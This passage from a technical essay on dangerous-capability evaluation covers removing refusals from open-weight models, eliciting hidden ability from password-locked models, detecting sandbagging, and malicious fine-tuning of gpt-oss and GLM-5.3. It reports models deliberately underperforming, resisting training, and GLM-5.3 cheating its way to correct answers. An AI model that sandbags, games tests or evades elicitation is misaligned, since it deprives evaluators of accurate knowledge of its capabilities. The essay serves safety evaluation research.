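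An unnoticed loss of accuracy makes S1 too low and can make a later fine-tune seem to add more capability than it did. Suppose the model in the ladder lost 20% of its accuracy when the evaluator removed its refusals. Without that loss, its score of 31% would have been about 39%. If fine-tuning on hazardous material raised the score to 46%, the apparent gain over S1 would be 15 points, but about 8 of them could be recovered ability. A thorough search for S2 might recover those 8 points first, but only if prompting or light training can reverse the damage.

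The same problem can affect the reference model used to calculate performance gap recovered. In the chemistry study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, if bypassing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals lowered its performance, the measured gap was too small and the calculated share that the open-weight models recovered was too large. The open-weight models could also have lost ability, but if ordinary chemistry text could have repaired the damage, the textbook control should have raised their scores more than it did.

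### The August 2026 study of open-weight models

*TamperBench*, a study published in August 2026, appears to find that open-weight models can lose their refusals without losing ability. According to the University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the researchers bypassed the safeguards of all 21 models they tested. Hossain and colleagues report in the paper that every model had at least one modified version that was much more harmful and kept most of its original capabilities.

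The researchers made a small loss a condition for including a result. For most combinations of model and technique, they tried 40 configurations, discarded any that reduced the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, and reported the remaining one with the highest harmfulness score. A model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5% and still qualify. When they dropped the condition and chose the most harmful version, the MMLU-Pro score of one fine-tuned Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 48 combinations of model and technique, the score fell by at least 10% in 28.

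*TamperBench* shows that someone willing to search can find a compliant version of a model with limited loss of general capability. This matters for security because an attacker needs only one good version. The paper does not show that removing refusals usually leaves general capability intact, and an evaluator who makes a single helpful-only version without checking it could easily get a damaged one.

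The 10% limit also applied only to MMLU-Pro. Changes in that score were unrelated to changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so a model could become worse at biology and still pass the filter. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, and the preliminary experiments covered only two larger ones.

Evaluators can use the same kind of search to get a better S1, by making several helpful-only versions and keeping one that rarely refuses and does well on harmless tests close to the hazardous field. Testing the model during training may also help. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) monitors behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which could reveal a point at which the model has stopped refusing but still has most of its ability.

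### Harmless proxy tests

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by asking questions that models have little reason to refuse. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark contains nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge related to dangerous work but are generally harmless in themselves, so the released model should score close to a helpful-only version.

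Dombrowski and colleagues further reduced the effect of refusals by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to A, B, C and D as the start of its response. They took the most probable of the four letters as its answer, even if the model would have begun with a refusal. This works only when an evaluator can see those probabilities and no separate filter blocks the question. Broad safeguards like those on Fable 5 could also interfere with harmless biology questions.

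Scoring only the answer letter also hides some kinds of damage. The fine-tuned Llama models kept their WMDP accuracy while their written answers to trivia questions got worse. When tampering lowered MMLU-Pro scores in *TamperBench*, WMDP scores tended to fall by less. A stable WMDP score is good evidence that a model has kept factual knowledge, but weaker evidence that it can still write a long, correct procedure or find its own mistakes.

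Dombrowski and colleagues estimated how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP by its rate of compliance with a separate set of dangerous requests. A hypothetical model with 80% accuracy and 4% compliance would score about 3%, and raising its compliance to 90% would raise the score to 72%. The calculation assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on WMDP's harmless questions. The researchers caution that it overstates the danger if models are less accurate on the dangerous requests, which seems likely because WMDP questions only require choosing among four options. Harmless tasks that require a long answer, such as writing the protocol for a routine experiment, would be more similar to the dangerous requests, and models would still have little reason to refuse them.

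## Finding how much the base model can already do

In the invented ladder of scores, the base model's best elicited score was 40%, and fine-tuning on hazardous material raised it to 46%. The 40% is only a lower bound on what the base model can do. If a better prompt would have produced 45%, fine-tuning added 1 point rather than 6.

Every score for a base model is a lower bound on its ability, because a failure may only mean that the evaluator used a poor prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform the task well. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but it can't supply the ability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary. Showing that a model lacks a capability would mean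 ruling out every reasonable prompt, and there are too many to try.

The fine-tuned model's 46% is also a lower bound, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than 6 points. It is more likely to be smaller, because the fine-tuned model was trained to give the kind of answer that scores well on the test.

### Elicitation methods in order of cost

Researchers test elicitation methods on *locked models*, which they train to show a known ability only when the prompt contains a password or other trigger. They can then measure how much of the ability a method recovers without the trigger.

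Rewriting the prompt takes little effort and can clear up a model's misunderstanding of the task, but its effect is hard to predict. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise, run at the UK AI Security Institute with two other organisations, in which one team trained five models, two of which held back on some tests. A second team tried to identify those two, partly by testing worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. Even apparently irrelevant prompts often raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of the models that held back. One model that held back, Cedar, gained less from prompting than two ordinary models did. An evaluator measuring how much the base model can do can count any real gain from a prompt, whatever explains it, but the absence of a gain is weak evidence that the model can do no better.

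Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can also make the base score too high. Suppose seventeen prompts are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 4.9 points, as in the earlier 100-question test. The best of the seventeen scores would beat the true score by almost 9 points on average, through luck. Using the same questions for every prompt reduces this bias because the errors are less independent. The evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

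Worked examples in the prompt show the model what a good answer looks like. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, using models they had instructed to answer incorrectly. Five examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from about 27% to 73%, but reduced Mistral-24B's from about 24% to 16%. Examples from the hazardous field could also give the model knowledge it lacked, so harmless examples from a neighbouring field are safer.

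Repeated sampling reveals abilities that a model shows only occasionally, but the evaluator needs a way to recognise success. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time, so pass@10 would overstate its ability. More attempts also won't help if the model never produces a good answer, and a well-made lock is meant to keep it from producing one.

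*Activation steering* changes the model's internal state while it answers. At each layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. An evaluator with examples of the model performing well and badly can take the difference between the average states in the two cases, scale it to length 1 and use it as a direction, *v*. Adding a fixed push along *v* often fails. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead set the model's position along *v* to the value *t* that it has when the model performs well:

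h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

In one locked model, that position was about −28 with the ability locked and +68 with it unlocked. The ability returned fairly suddenly at around +31, about 61% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one. Moving the position to 0 therefore recovered only 34% of the hidden ability on average, while moving it to the unlocked value recovered 98%. The method needs examples of good performance, which are hard to get. Le and colleagues mostly got theirs by using the password, and a version that didn't use it recovered only about 28% of a hidden dangerous capability.

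The most demanding method is light fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations. A cautious evaluator begins with harmless or neighbouring tasks, to avoid teaching the model the answers. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, demonstrations from one group of locked subjects usually unlocked the others, even when each group had its own password. Training on subjects that had not been locked was much less effective. Taylor and colleagues found a similar limit. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on one of them usually improved its results on the others. The second locked model, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not reveal this. Training on neighbouring tasks can therefore expose a general problem with the model's answers but may miss one confined to the hazardous field.

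### Results on locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024. They trained a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password gave them a known level to aim for. Their main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code and answering MMLU questions.

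On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. On MMLU, this took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a single answer letter gives the model far less to learn from than a whole program.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below the scores they reached with the password, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. An evaluator who fine-tunes on mediocre answers may underestimate what the model can do.

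Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model produced too few correct solutions for training to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to elicit ability from password-locked models. They also built a stronger lock by training some of these models further, so that a model's internal representations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. They call these models *circuit-broken*. On multiple-choice questions, prompting elicited the ability of both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning elicited the circuit-broken model's ability. Hofstätter and colleagues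 concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

Later tests complicate that ranking. Niyigaba and colleagues tried several methods on both kinds of locked model, using versions of Mistral, and measured the following accuracies without the password:

| Method | Password-locked, pretrained | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, pretrained | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
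|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a low-rank adapter | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning selected parts of the network | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Both standard forms of fine-tuning did worse than prompting on the password-locked models, and their results varied widely between runs. In the study's main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned on only four demonstrations. If they did the same here, they probably used too little data, since Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations for multiple-choice questions.

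Fine-tuning did much better on a larger set of locked models. Le and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores each method recovered. Across eleven password-locked models answering school science questions, fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap, depending on the model, and their version of steering recovered 94% to 101%. Random noise never recovered more than 3%. Their steering method also recovered 99% and 94% on two password-locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a Gemma model. The earlier finding against steering therefore applies to one particular steering method.

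Circuit-breaking was harder to undo. On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, steering made the score slightly worse and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model still had the ability, since it came within 4 points of the original model's accuracy when given the password. An evaluator who fine-tuned this model without knowing the password would have greatly underestimated its ability.

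An apparent success can depend on the scoring. Le and colleagues tested steering on the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at the answer letter, but the figure fell to 35% when they required coherent text.

Fine-tuning has the best overall record because it doesn't rely on the model to produce a good answer first. A prompt works only if it doesn't trigger the lock, and reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Demonstrations supply those successes directly, and training on them adjusts the weights that were producing the bad answers. Prompting can still work better on a particular model, so an evaluator should try several methods, alone and in combination, and keep the highest score that holds up on new questions.

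### When an elicited score can serve as a ceiling

A developer deciding whether to release a model would like an upper bound on its ability. Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the conditions under which elicitation could provide one.

If the evaluator only prompts a helpful-only version, the argument requires that the evaluator has listed all the plausible reasons for underperformance, that helpful-only training has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. The reasons Redwood Research lists include an aversion to harmful tasks, a habit of imitating humans when the model could do better, and deliberate underperformance (*sandbagging*).

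The exercise by Taylor and colleagues makes the first premise look weak. Ordinary models improved with prompts that nobody expected to help, so they had been underperforming for reasons nobody had listed.

The second premise depends on how widespread the underperformance is. Redwood Research argues that helpful-only training should remove a general aversion to harm, because the aversion would also show up during that training. Underperformance confined to a few strategically important tests could survive it. Consistent with this, when Taylor and colleagues trained their models to stop refusing, refusals dropped almost to zero, but performance on most tests fell. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, often using material closer to the tests.

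To support the third premise, an evaluator might argue that the model cannot work out how to sandbag, or that its scores match what would be expected from its size and other abilities. Redwood Research judged that models at the time of the essay could barely do the necessary reasoning. That judgement is now out of date, given the evidence Taylor and colleagues cite that frontier models can behave differently under evaluation and imitate less capable systems.

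Comparing a model's behavior with expected patterns is also unreliable. Cedar's trainers had taught it to imitate a real weaker model, and the second team found nothing suspicious in its answers. The team did become suspicious of Yew because it looked too weak for its apparent size, but Yew was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model that its makers had padded with layers that did nothing.

Fine-tuning on the capability in question replaces these premises with two others. Whatever holds the model back on the test must also hold it back on the training tasks, and training must remove it. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split randomly into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task and that task is in the test half, training doesn't address the sandbagging. Oak is a real example of such selective underperformance.

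The second premise holds only if training penalizes underperformance, which requires demonstrations or grading at least as good as the model's hidden ability. The Llama 7B demonstrations did not meet that standard, and human demonstrations may not either once models surpass the people writing them. Models may also do best with strategies that no human would demonstrate. Redwood Research notes, for example, that AI agents on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants.

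Even with good training data, the optimisation has to work. Redwood Research expects it usually will, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model could learn from few examples. The results for password locks support this, but the circuit-broken model that recovered at most 19% is a counterexample.

Even a sound ceiling applies only to the elicitation methods that exist when the evaluator sets it. Redwood Research argues that a skilled team can stand in for a specific group of attackers, but probably not for the whole machine-learning research community. After a developer releases a model's weights, other people can apply better methods to it for years. An estimate of S2 for an open-weight model should therefore include the date it was made and some margin for better elicitation methods.

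### Deliberate underperformance and the realism of locks

On a multiple-choice test, a score well below chance can expose deliberate underperformance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to identify patients who exaggerate their symptoms. Someone who knows nothing about 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and would get 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests. A score that low suggests that the respondent knows the answers and is avoiding them, provided every response is a valid option. When told to underperform, the small language models in *Below-Chance Blindness* tended to favour certain answer positions, which can leave the score close to chance and the underperformance undetected.

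Other signs are no more reliable. In the final round of the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the second team correctly classified only one of the five models without training them, and two with training. Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. One demonstration from the relevant test recovered the full hidden performance of both locked models, although the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises and the researchers confirmed it afterwards. An evaluator measuring what a fine-tune added can use this, because the recovered ability belongs to the base model whether its low score came from deliberate underperformance or a misread question.

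Latent abilities that arise naturally may not be as easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to perform well with the password, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment with small models, they found that unlocking models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired it later, though the total was still small. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with goals of their own might resist elicitation more than password-locked models do.

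Success against one kind of underperformance may be weak evidence of success against another. Le and colleagues compared models fine-tuned to underperform with models instructed to do so, and found that the relevant directions inside the network were almost unrelated. Steering based on the instructed models recovered about 0% of the ability in the fine-tuned ones. The choice of training method also matters. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models trained to hold back resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning recovered the ability.

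Redwood Research suggests testing elicitation on models made to underperform in several ways, which would at least show whether a method depends on one mechanism. No such test can reveal an ability that the researchers don't know how to bring out, because they can only compare the result with a score they have already seen.

### Using one fine-tune to measure another

The method with the best record is a fine-tune, so it may add new ability to the base model when the evaluator is trying to measure only what the model already has. Too little training leaves S2 too low, as any weak search does. If the evaluator trains the model too much, S2 includes newly taught ability, and the later fine-tune appears to add less than it does.

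Training can overshoot quickly. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 13 points, but fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270%. The extra 22 points may have come from latent ability that the password did not bring out, from new ability, or from both. The procedure also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which would inflate the gain somewhat. Training also raised the scores of models with no lock, including two that each gained 10 points on one test.

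In tic-tac-toe, one demonstration brought most models to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. A single training example can therefore contain the whole answer, so limiting the number of examples isn't enough to ensure that fine-tuning measures what a model can already do rather than teaching it something new.

The content of the examples is a better starting point. An evaluator can extend the dictionary test from prompts to training data and ask whether the examples would let a model that lacks the ability pass. To check, they can train a model known to lack the knowledge on the same examples, such as one whose developer filtered hazardous material out of its pretraining data. If that model improves just as much, the ability probably comes from the examples. Training the base model on weak answers also helps.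 When Greenblatt and colleagues did this with answers from the same weak source that their locked models imitated, scores rose slightly on two of four tasks, a gain that had little to do with the quality of the answers.

The evaluator should still limit the amount of training, and should set the limit before seeing any results. For tasks with long answers, up to 16 demonstrations is a reasonable convention. Taylor and colleagues allowed their second team that many, and one demonstration was enough for both locked models. Because the toy models with deeper locks needed up to four times as much data, one further run with 64 demonstrations is a sensible check. Multiple-choice tests may need several hundred examples. These should come from harmless neighbouring subjects, since several hundred hazardous facts could teach the model the field being tested.

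Within that limit, the evaluator should plot the score against the number of examples. A jump after one or two examples followed by a plateau points to elicitation. A slow, steady rise is harder to interpret. It could mean the model is learning, but the locked models also needed hundreds of MMLU examples to recover knowledge they already had. Measuring how much information the model absorbed from the examples can help in such cases. As with prompts, the evaluator should choose the best version using questions that are not in the final test.

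The fine-tuned model should get the same light training before the final comparison. The evaluator can then report the base model's best score both with and without that training. Suppose the refusal-free base model reaches 35% with prompts, worked examples and repeated sampling, and 40% after light fine-tuning, while the model fine-tuned on hazardous material scores 46% both before and after the same light training. The hazardous fine-tuning then appears to have added between 6 and 11 points, depending on whether the 5 points from light training reflect ability the base model already had.

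## Fine-tuning to raise dangerous capability

S3, the next score in the ladder, measures the model after fine-tuning on the hazardous field. An evaluator can test a published fine-tune directly to find out what it added. Before a developer releases a model's weights, the fine-tunes that matter do not exist yet, so the developer can make one by training the model as an attacker would, then measure the result. Wallace and colleagues called this *malicious fine-tuning* in their study of gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence about a retrained version.

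### Specifying the attacker and the tests

The worst case depends on who does the training. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data in the hazardous field, and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, $1 million would pay for 1,000 AI processors for about three weeks. They also assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The exercise would make little sense without that limit, because an attacker who could do so would hardly need the released weights.

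OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker. It used its most effective internal reinforcement learning techniques and the same training software it uses for its reasoning models, which few attackers could match. Building some of the datasets probably also took more expertise than a novice would have. A low score after this training is therefore fairly reassuring about novices, but less so about a well-funded group with better data, because OpenAI describes its training sets as relatively small and incomplete.

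The evaluator then decides which tasks to train on and which to keep for the test. Training tasks should closely resemble the test, since an attacker would choose relevant practice material, but they must not contain the test's answers. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues sorted capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions by difficulty. They trained on 264 challenges from the high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets and kept the professional set for the test.

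The researchers used a third set of tasks, from the public hacking benchmark Cybench, to decide when to stop training, after dropping some challenges that overlapped with their other sets. They monitored the model's score on these tasks because a model trained too long on a few hundred challenges can memorise them and get worse at new ones. Choosing the stopping point with the highest professional score instead would have inflated the result, just as reporting the best of many prompts does.

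Leaked answers can make any fine-tuned model look more capable than it is. The gpt-oss agent had web access during the cybersecurity tests, and people publish solutions to old competition challenges online. Wallace and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, search a few times for websites with solutions or source code for each challenge, and they blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's answer or, in most cases, its name, and they saw no cheating through the browser. Blocking websites doesn't help when the answers are in the model's pretraining data, so for one of the biology tests the researchers asked experts for protocols they had used in their own laboratories that weren't available online.

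An agent may also find a shortcut inside the test environment. When the Chinese company Z.ai tested its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, the company deleted version-control records, which can show how developers fixed a flaw, and allowed access to only a few essential websites. The security firm Irregular caught the same model cheating in separate tests, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning could make this problem worse because it rewards whatever passes the automatic check. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of successful attempts from both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

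### The biology results for gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. Their base model was a near-final version that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning and safety training. They first produced a helpful-only version, which almost never refused unsafe requests and kept the original's performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then trained for biology and cybersecurity in separate runs. The helpful-only version corresponds to S1 on the ladder. Both domain-trained versions could also browse the web, so their scores correspond to S4, where tools are added, rather than S3.

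The biology training combined public and internal question sets with data for teaching web research. In early experiments, gpt-oss trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers also used o3 to insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to identify them. The model could already use a browser, but the researchers trained it further to search the web in the middle of its reasoning because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised biology scores.

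The main comparison used four tests. The three open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all without malicious fine-tuning. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
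| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | 1 point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers identifying errors in protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers about what went wrong in an experiment | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | Lower | Significantly higher |

The expert baselines for the two tests are calculated differently, so "beating the experts" means something different on each. On Tacit Knowledge, the 80% baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers, which is usually higher than a typical individual's score because individual mistakes cancel out. On ProtocolQA, the 54% baseline is the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores, so about one expert in five did better.

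The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much knowledge the training added.

Gryphon Free Response was the only one of the four tests that the released model refused to a substantial degree, so refusals can explain little of the improvement on the other three. If the researchers' attribution is right, browsing must account for most of the gain on those three. The biology examples seem to have added less. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built a special dataset for that skill.

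Four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had similar results. They covered knowledge of dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and expertise that only a few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Most of the comparisons with other open-weight models favoured gpt-oss, which had extra training and a browser that the others lacked. When the released gpt-oss had no browser, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI used the comparison with other models to judge how much risk the release would add, but measuring how much the fine-tuning added requires a comparison with gpt-oss before the extra training.

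The researchers also tried using more compute at test time, by having the model answer each question several times independently and taking the most common answer. This did not improve scores on Tacit Knowledge or TroubleshootingBench either, so random errors probably did not limit the model's performance.

#### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets before pretraining gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether this had weakened the model, since an attacker might then gain a lot by training it on the missing material. They compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that scored similarly on general tests but was pretrained without the same reduction. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

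The two models also performed similarly on biology. The researchers concluded that the reduction had made little difference and that an attacker might not get a quick gain by adding biology data back. The second conclusion is less secure, because some other difference between gpt-oss and o4-mini could have hidden a loss from the reduced data. A model can also still learn a lot from half a dataset. OpenAI separately filtered out hazardous biological material, and the researchers acknowledge that training gpt-oss on the removed documents might produce gains that reinforcement learning did not.

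### Why the cybersecurity scores barely moved

Wallace and colleagues trained the cybersecurity version on the 264 training challenges, giving it a terminal with standard security tools. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the confidence intervals. Those intervals were probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the model's attempts at each challenge, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges. They also used the 5th and 95th percentiles, which give a 90% interval rather than the 95% they report.

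The researchers also tested gpt-oss on five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent must complete a sequence of steps to reach a goal. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0%. Since only complete solutions counted, fine-tuning could have helped gpt-oss get further into the ranges without changing its score. A test that gave credit for each completed step would have detected a small gain better.

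Removing refusals and adding web access, the main sources of improvement in biology, helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the cybersecurity evaluations, so removing refusals could not raise its score. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced information that helped it make progress in only 4%.

The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. In the cyber ranges, it also made poor use of hints. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent, so training on a few hundred more challenges was unlikely to fix these problems.

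The researchers also tried fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, including a version in which gpt-oss first put the solutions into its own words. In another method, they let the model generate several possible next actions and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

Repeated attempts could raise the score further, but slowly. From the results for smaller numbers of attempts, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. The formula they fitted allows for the tendency of a model to fail in the same way each time:

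pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. When *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower *α* means that each retry adds less. Suppose *p* is 20%. Seven independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success above 75%. If *α* is about 0.31, reaching 75% would take 367 attempts, which are equivalent to only about six independent ones. An attacker searching open-source code on their own computers may be able to make hundreds of attempts, but that many failures on someone else's live system would risk discovery.

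The small improvement is still a lower bound on what fine-tuning could have achieved. The training challenges covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffolding was basic. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents did better when scaffolding tracked their progress and delegated work to other agents. With more varied training tasks and better scaffolding, the same budget might have produced a larger gain.

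### METR's review of the method

METR reviewed the plan for the gpt-oss experiments before OpenAI released the model. It saw an early draft with preliminary results for o4-mini, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR made 17, six of which it considered urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. In its table, METR lists eight as implemented and another as partially addressed, which may account for the difference.

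After METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, fixed it and reran every model. The correction was important because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a faulty score could have affected whether OpenAI judged a model to be dangerous. METR also recommended training on tasks more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI did so using the protocols containing deliberate errors.

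METR wanted refusal rates from before and after fine-tuning, along with a breakdown of which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of capability. OpenAI responded by publishing several results for the version that had only anti-refusal training. Readers can use these results to calculate how much a score rose after the refusals had gone, but the results do not classify each failure.

OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation about its risk thresholds. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. METR asked which test results would place a model in that category and why. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did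 not share them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the fine-tuned gpt-oss came to "High", or whether slightly higher scores from better training would have changed the decision to release gpt-oss.

METR notes that its review was not fully independent. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

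METR also notes that it was not asked to examine cases outside the threat model, such as a biology start-up heavily retraining gpt-oss and publishing the new weights for others to build on. A company training a model for ordinary commercial reasons could raise its dangerous capability further than the assumed attacker would.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can achieve with additional training on a large scale. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. In the model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai states that both use the same base model, meaning the pretrained model, and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the training after pretraining. Z.ai does not specify whether the new training started from the released GLM-5.2 or from an earlier point, so GLM-5.3 may be a separate branch from the same pretrained model rather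 than a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2.

The most demanding comparison comes from Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help. The binary exploitation test has 100 tasks, and in each the model must take full control of how an open-source program runs. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the report's scores on this test as 0% for GLM-5.2 and 4% for GLM-5.3. The table combines these results with scores that Z.ai published.

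| Test | Source of scores | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation (100 tasks) | Anthropic | 0% | 4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit (869 tasks) | Z.ai | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (869 tasks) | Z.ai | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CyberGym, finding vulnerabilities | Z.ai | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| DeepSWE, ordinary programming | Z.ai | 46.2% | 66.9% |

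According to Vonk, Anthropic interprets the change from zero to 4% as evidence that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold. The scores alone are weak evidence of this. If the two models were equally able and each had one attempt at each task, all four successes would go to GLM-5.3 by chance one time in sixteen. GLM-5.2's zero is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.7%, so it does not prove that the older model lacked the ability.

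ExploitGym provides much stronger evidence of a gain. According to Anthropic, which contributed to the benchmark, it draws on 898 vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. On the 869 tasks Z.ai ran, the share solved with the two-hour limit rose from 3.3% to 12.1%. Even if the two models had faced different samples of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be about 6 to 11 percentage points. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

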